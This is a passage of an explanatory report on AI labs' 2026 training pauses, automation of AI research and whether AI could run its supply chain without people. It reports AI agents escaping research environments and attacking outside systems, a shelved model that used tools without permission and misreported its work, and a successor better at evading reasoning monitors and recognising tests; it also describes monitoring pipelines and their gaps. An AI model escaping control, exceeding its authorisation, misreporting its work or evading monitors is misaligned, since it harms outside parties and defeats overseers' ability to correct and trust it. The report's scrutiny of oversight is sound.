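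In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI immediately paused the research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then decided job by job which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It announced these pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two weeks were apparently over by then, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

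OpenAI's other reason was Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rulebook required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

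OpenAI's announcements do not name the people who made these decisions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, defended the pause on X by saying it had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. The pause covered training but not the use of existing models, as the technology site tbreak pointed out, so customers noticed little. Smaller training runs and evaluations also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

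OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements came with "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also estimated that monitoring its models' work takes about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI didn't say when the hold began, but it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, according to its technical report on the July incident, so the hold probably lasted no more than about 40 days. The hold applied to future versions of Astra. The first version was already close to release, and OpenAI began releasing it to customers as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built this model on its largest training run up to then, with more than 100,000 chips.

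OpenAI justified the release mostly with its own tests. One gave models very hard security tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests were different, so both results could be right. The institute reported its result on 28 September, almost four weeks after the release, and until then the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

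### Eleven days in September

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models, in the widest stop of the year. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

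During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to escape from its research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the environment to the outside. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. However, it had not established exactly how the model had got out on 20 September, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said on 22 October that they had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

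OpenAI restarted training on the condition that its most advanced models use a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI also proposed a change that could matter more than either pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

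The warehouse head in the previous section had a weak veto because refusing a plan left her with a result she liked even less. A safety case makes refusing easier because a training run doesn't continue until someone has justified it. A busy reviewer who does nothing therefore delays the training, whereas inaction by the California reviewer lets a warning through, lawfully or not.

OpenAI already treats its most serious alarms in a similar way. When its monitoring detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, and the pause still depends on someone carrying it out.

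### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

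The first problem came partly from the model's intended design. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed it to work more independently and not give up at the first obstacle. In testing, it sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests, according to S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

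The cancellation was a limited sacrifice for OpenAI, which kept GPT-6 Astra on sale and went ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol, from its line of models for everyday work. Origo reports that OpenAI can also use the base of the shelved model to train later ones.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects.

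It is less clear whether OpenAI solved the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That seems close to the second fault Jain described. The card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much it improved on the shelved GPT-6.1, which may have been much worse. At the least, OpenAI didn't require the successor to match GPT-6 Astra in honest reporting.

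GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks these monitors will soon have little value where it matters. If he is right, OpenAI's evidence for restarting in October will soon weaken, because it relied partly on monitors detecting an agent that tried to escape.

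### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic also stopped some of its own work after similar incidents. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks that a model trains on) for several weeks.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident.

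Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

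This is a reasonable argument about one company stopping alone, but it makes the promise nearly meaningless when the leading companies are close together. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not oblige either to stop, however dangerous their models were. It would bind only a company far enough ahead to lose little by stopping.

The newsletter Transformer covered the change in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but both companies paused voluntarily that summer. Anthropic's written promise therefore seems to have made little difference to whether it stopped. The promise would matter most if the company did not want to stop, a case the new policy leaves open.

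OpenAI's rule is no harder to change. On the day OpenAI announced the August pause, it also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, because OpenAI wants them to cover training as well as release. But the company writes the rules, decides whether it has met them and can replace them.

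### Whether the vetoes worked

There is a good case that human vetoes worked, since everything OpenAI decided to stop did stop. Forkast called the August hold the first time a leading laboratory had halted its largest training effort over safety. Mowshowitz, who is usually hard to please, was "very happy to see this", but added that the follow-through would matter.

OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to keep going. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until next year, while Anthropic was days away from its own. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since said that pausing hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

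Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, criticised the August announcement as "safety by press release", according to tbreak, and questioned whether companies' own safeguards are enough if no government checks them. A sceptic could add that the vetoes came after the harm, were short, and depended on a few executives.

The first complaint is right about the July and September pauses, which came after agents had already got out. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used either model.

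OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, satisfied with its new security, and another model got out 23 days later. The August pause was therefore too short, or at least fixed too little. The October restart came with a much stricter condition, which suggests that the company learned from this. I would put more weight on the restart conditions than on the number of days, because a short pause isn't a failure if it lasts until the company has fixed the problem.

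The pauses are also a weaker test of whether OpenAI would stop despite commercial pressure than they look, because by September it had business reasons to stop as well. It had apologised to Australia for its handling of one incident, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and other AI companies. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a bad product to sell to businesses. A harder test would be a model that customers love and whose risks fall entirely on other people. Of the five stops, the hold on the largest run comes closest, since customers weren't waiting for that run and the danger was mostly to outsiders.

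I find the complaint about executives the hardest to answer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own structure, and a different chief executive or board could make different choices without breaking any law.

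OpenAI's executives are better placed to use a veto than a manager who approves an AI system's dismissals, because they decide on a few large matters a year, have experts to study them, and can refuse without losing their jobs. They had effective control over which training runs went ahead, but not over each thing an agent did during a run, and they stopped whole runs because they couldn't stop individual actions in time. These vetoes delayed the next models by weeks and changed how OpenAI trains them, but did not permanently rule out any capability.

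### Machines and outsiders as checks

OpenAI is automating much of the closer supervision of its models. Classifiers, which are simple detectors, inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. The system pages people at the last stage. In released models, monitors can stop an agent automatically. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the agent can continue. In software connected directly to the model, the task ends.

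The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". An automatic stop can be faster than any committee, and people still choose what triggers it. But someone who sees only the cases the machines pass on has much the same problem as the warehouse head, who chose among the options the system gave her. And if a monitor missed an escape, the executives would have no reason to pause anything.

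In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

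A six-person team from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

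That would make it harder for OpenAI to restart training on weak evidence without anyone knowing. It wouldn't let Apollo stop the run.

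## Who directs AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most decisions in AI research are smaller than whether to stop a training run. Someone picks an idea to test, writes the code, launches the run, works out why it failed and decides whether to try again. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of this work their models do. Both report that AI does a fast-growing share of it while people keep control of the direction. The figures support the claim about AI's growing share much better than the claim about human control.

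### Anthropic's index

Anthropic measures the automation of its research and development with its R&D Automation Index. The company split the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic then used internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate how much of each task Claude did every month.

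The ratings follow a scale devised by Epoch AI, which wants laboratories to describe automation in the same terms:

- At AL0, people do the task without AI.
- At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of the task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", the AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result.
- At AL5, the AI finds the problem, decides what work it requires, and develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved.

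Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. That share includes the 26% that Claude led, but some coverage, such as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, describes the whole share as collaboration.

The word "leads" overstates the role AL4 describes. A new employee would lead her work in this sense if her boss sent her a one-line email and she handed in a finished analysis two days later, even though her boss chose the subject and can throw the analysis away.

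Anthropic used its own Claude models to make the ratings, so it checked them against staff ratings. Claude and a staff member gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. The 26% could still be far too high if Claude tended to rate its own contribution one level too high, because "collaborates" and "leads" are one level apart and such errors would not lower the 97%.

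The rise is more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would have inflated both the February and August ratings. Changing the rating model or keeping fuller records could have produced part of the increase, but neither seems likely to explain a jump from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

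By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the agents' total.

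People also intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure counts both corrections that rescued a project and quick answers to questions, so it is hard to tell how much direction people gave. But if most tasks of this length need some help, tasks of several days probably need more. OpenAI's intern therefore seems to be an assistant that a researcher has to check on.

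OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. As evidence, it cites a breakdown of the text its agents produce, sorted by type of work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text, much less than code, technical help and the monitoring of runs.

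Counting text is a poor way to find out who makes decisions, because decisions are short. A researcher who asks an agent which of three ideas to drop may get a one-line answer, while the code for the other two may run to thousands of lines. If researchers began accepting every such answer, the planning share would hardly change. OpenAI would learn more by counting how often its researchers act against an agent's advice, which is also the best test of JPMorgan's voting software.

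Agents have already taken the place of some colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell this year, and one team stopped holding them.

### Two papers that the authors rejected

Agents do very well at research tasks with a clear score. In one benchmark, they get the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where a program can measure every attempt.

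Open-ended research has no such score, and the usual substitute, anonymous peer review, is unreliable. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company testing an AI researcher could also submit dozens of papers and report only the one that was accepted.

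*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two papers that were under review at NeurIPS but not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference.

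The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. However, the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

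Both research agents also managed their resources badly, but by using too little, whereas the vending agents kept buying stock while close to bankruptcy. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, despite encouragement to use it, and stopped hours early with papers that fell short of their own standards. They also ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper.

The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers, was already arguing that AI would amplify people more than replace them. To check whether a fault in their setup had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of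 them.

The experiment shows that these agents were poor at answering an open question. It doesn't show whether they could have chosen a good one, because the humans also supplied the question in each case.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, people still need 20 days for the rest, and the project takes 28 days in all. It has become 3.6 times faster, although most of the work has become ten times faster. If the agents took no time at all, the people's 20 days would remain, so the project could never become more than five times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

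speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents do and *s* is how many times faster they do it. In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10. If *p* rises to 0.95, people need 5 days and the agents 9.5, which makes the project 6.9 times faster. However fast the agents became, the project could not be more than 20 times faster.

| Share automated (*p*) | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Ceiling |
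|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Running many projects in parallel does not avoid the ceiling. A researcher who must spend 20 days on each project can finish only five in 100 days, no matter how many agents she has.

Anthropic already has this problem. Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People are indispensable there, but the formula also explains why a company would want to change that, because the longer people hold up the work, the more the company gains by doing without them. With 80% of the work automated, making the agents ten times faster again raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Giving 15 of the 20 days of human work to the agents the company already has raises it to 6.9.

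The formula also poses a problem for Anthropic's hopes. In one of the futures it sketched in June, efficiency keeps improving while people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder. A hundredfold gain requires people to do less than 1% of the work, which is under 24 minutes of a task that used to take a 40-hour week. A thousandfold gain leaves them under two and a half minutes. The 100 people could still set broad goals, but they would have about as much time to direct each piece of work as California's overloaded reviewer had for a written warning.

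### How much faster research is going

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up research are unreliable. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative. METR also objected that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it.

People may also mistake speed for value. In a separate METR survey (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that people use cheap agents for jobs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a fourth version of a chart.

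Even an accurate figure for staff would not show how fast the models improve, because that also depends on computing power. Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude Mythos, a model from this spring, made them about four times more productive. The company thought doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough.

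Under the bottleneck formula, this disagreement comes down to a small difference in how much of the process is human work. If overall progress doubles when people work 40 times faster, human work accounts for about 51% of the process. If it doubles when they work five times faster, the share is about 62%. Nobody can measure the share that precisely, so a company could honestly believe that a doubling was far off when it was already close.

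In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, Globaia reports. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster.

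Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. When METR added other companies' models to its test-score comparison, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR thought the lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals after trailing them in 2025.

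A speed-up of 1.7 is also far below any limit the index implies. If Claude contributes to 90% of the work and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the limit is 10. To reach 1.7 overall, Claude would need to make its 90% only about 1.8 times faster. This fits METR's finding that the gains come mainly from AI helping researchers, because at AL3 a person directs the work closely and still spends much of the day on it.

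### Which human contributions would last

Epoch AI's map of research work, published in June, divides the work into 62 tasks. By its ratings, which Epoch AI describes as best guesses, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. In the same ratings, people still choose what to work on, divide up the computing power and decide what to release, and AI only helps them think.

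Choosing what to work on involves a skill and a preference. The skill, which researchers call taste, is predicting which idea will succeed, and agents' lack of it looks temporary. After METR's report, all six contributors to the AI Futures Project's November forecast expected an AI to match the taste of the best people at an AI company sometime in 2027. They call the analysis highly preliminary, and it relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company. Writers at Scheme, an AI publication, replied that a one-time jump fits the same data as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration does. If the jump came from one larger training run, they would expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

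The preference is about what the company wants from its models. Someone has to decide whether next year's model should be better at selling insurance or at finding tumours, and a good prediction of which project will succeed does not settle that. People would lose this choice by no longer making it, not because a machine had become more skilled, so it is the kind of veto Amodei wants people to keep.

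The human role in judging results looks more fragile. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. Automated judgement was therefore already fairly good. The agents failed because they responded to the criticism by adding caveats instead of redoing the work, and better training might fix that within a few model generations.

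People are losing this role anyway because agents do more work than people can check. At OpenAI, a researcher who did nothing but check agents would have about two and a half hours for each agent's working day. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. One automated monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month, and people reviewed those within a week. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and only about 50 reached a human reviewer. Anthropic's staff set the rules for this filtering but see almost none of the work.

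Better models cannot replace human responsibility, because it requires someone who can lose a job, pay damages or go to prison. Kazakhstan's financial regulator gave this reason for saying that a company director must be human. The need for a responsible person also means that the top level of Anthropic's scale depends partly on permission, since a person approves the work at AL4 but not at AL5. If Anthropic stopped requiring approval for a task that Claude already does well, the task would move to AL5 without any improvement in Claude. The first month in which the index shows fully automated work may therefore reflect a manager's decision more than a technical advance.

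A person can be responsible for work without having any control over it, though. An engineer who approves 50 changes a day without reading them is still responsible for all 50.

### Being needed and being in charge

Anthropic's code reviewers are needed, since work piles up when they are away. But they do not choose what Claude builds, and when they reject code, Claude usually rewrites it. The research lead who set the goal is in charge of the project, even if she takes a two-week holiday and the agents never have to wait for her.

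At both companies, people still seem to make the larger decisions. They choose the goals, allocate the chips and decide what to release, and OpenAI's executives used this authority when they stopped training runs this summer. Agents now make smaller decisions of the same kind. They launch experiments, which use computing power, and at OpenAI they start other agents to help them. A researcher who lets her agents use $600 worth of AI a day gives them a budget of about $150,000 over a working year, and they decide much of how to spend it.

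She has control partly because agents are still bad at open-ended research and need her to redirect them, and partly because the company gives her the authority to choose. Better agents would not need her to redirect them, but she would keep that authority. She might then choose from an agent's list of projects, like the warehouse head who could only accept or refuse a plan.

The need for human work therefore delays a transfer of control over AI research, and evidence from METR and OpenAI indicates that it still does. It does not prevent the transfer, because the human share of the work can shrink while the people in charge keep their titles.

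People still have some power because their work is needed. If Anthropic's reviewers refused to approve code for a dangerous project, they could delay it even without the formal right to cancel it. But if a company needed only 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the other 9,900 could no longer slow it down by refusing to work.

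## Whether AI could keep its chips and power running without people

An AI model that could do every AI researcher's job would still need miners, chip engineers, electricians and repair crews to keep its machines running. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, has proposed a milestone for when that need would end. She calls it *self-sufficient AI*, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Her test is to imagine that a plague kills every human being. The AI systems are self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves afterwards.

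She wrote in early 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks her forecast is far too early. In their Asterisk magazine debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gave a median of 50 years, and put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

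Cotra chose the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Once AI reached it, the need for human work would no longer limit AI at all.

### What the machines would have to do

To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair their power stations, cooling equipment and servers as these wore out. To grow, they would also need to:

1. mine very pure quartz and many other materials;
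2. turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips;
3. build the lithography machines that do the etching, and the machines that make their parts;
4. put up data centres and power stations;
5. build the robots that do all of this, including the robots that build robots.

Very few companies can do some of these steps. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the Dutch company ASML has a unique position in the most advanced lithography, the Taiwanese company TSMC is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the memory. Globaia has mapped 109 stages in 15 countries, and at 32 of them a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

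Cotra's milestone depends on what work people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. If AI systems could run a power station through robots but human crews still ran it, the systems might not survive the plague. She expects AI to take over such work within a couple of years of being able to do it, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own plants.

### Ten years or fifty

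Cotra expects AI to master office work and physical work in parallel. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the early 2030s AI will probably outdo the best human experts at anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and might be running the factories that make their chips within a year or two. She thinks robots are held back mainly by their software, and that their hardware is closer to good enough. If she is right, better software would make existing robots much more useful.

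Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

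He is cautious because he has seen robots that worked but still spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship's food-delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is much bigger now, but the robots are not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs and thin profits. By his rough estimate, Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the last 1% would take.

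Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a chip factory, or fab, offers much larger profits than delivering lunch. Lee wondered whether replacing fab workers would speed up chip production. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so making new fabs easier to build and staff would be very valuable.

Lee's strongest point is about tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have and nobody has written down. He argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out again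 by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Her second answer assumes that AI will learn much faster than the people replacing the vanished workers would. That is plausible, but it is also most of what she and Lee disagree about.

Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems might manage without large robots, by directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

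### Robots at work in 2026

Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, which brought the total in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Annual installations would then grow about 7% a year after 2026, far too slowly for robots to replace most physical work within ten years.

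Sales of humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape and can use tools and buildings designed for people, are growing much faster, from almost nothing. The federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, and many of those went to researchers or to firms collecting training data. Using a broader count, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments have since quadrupled, though most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

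The humanoid robots already in use are slow. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At exactly 98% and 40 seconds a part, a robot would fail about once every 33 minutes, and someone would have to fix the problem. In a year, about a dozen robots worked some 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts. That is 60 parts an hour, roughly one robot's pace, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all of them, or about 80 hours each. A person on an ordinary shift works around 2,000 hours a year.

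A robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina worked more than 1,250 hours in under a year but did only one operation, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Renault, which already runs 11,000 conventional robots, says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, but it plans to go from ten humanoid robots at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later.

These numbers favour Lee, but one experiment favours Cotra on the question of brains and bodies. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not been trained in. They completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, but otherwise under the same conditions, completed 9%, so the improvement came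 from better training alone. Figure ran the test itself, though, and a 56% success rate on household chores is still far too low for looking after a power station.

Data centres look easier to automate. Meta is testing one robot that plugs in network cables and another that presses power buttons when a person instructs it remotely, according to Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026). One employee thought automation could replace up to 80% of some people's workload, though the headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* gave this as "up to 80% of human workload". AI data centres typically employ only 15 to 300 people, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 1,000 permanent jobs, compared with 7,500 during construction. So construction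 is much further from automation than daily operation.

The evidence on fabs is thinner. Samsung plans to make its factories worldwide fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports, citing Bloomberg. The report describes humanoids on assembly lines, so it offers little evidence on whether automation could handle the settings of a lithography machine. Chemical plants give some idea of the difficulty. Experienced workers there can tell from a machine's noise or vibration what is wrong with it, and teaching this to robots will take time, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

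### How fast robots could multiply

A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and the current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought all of it. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots.

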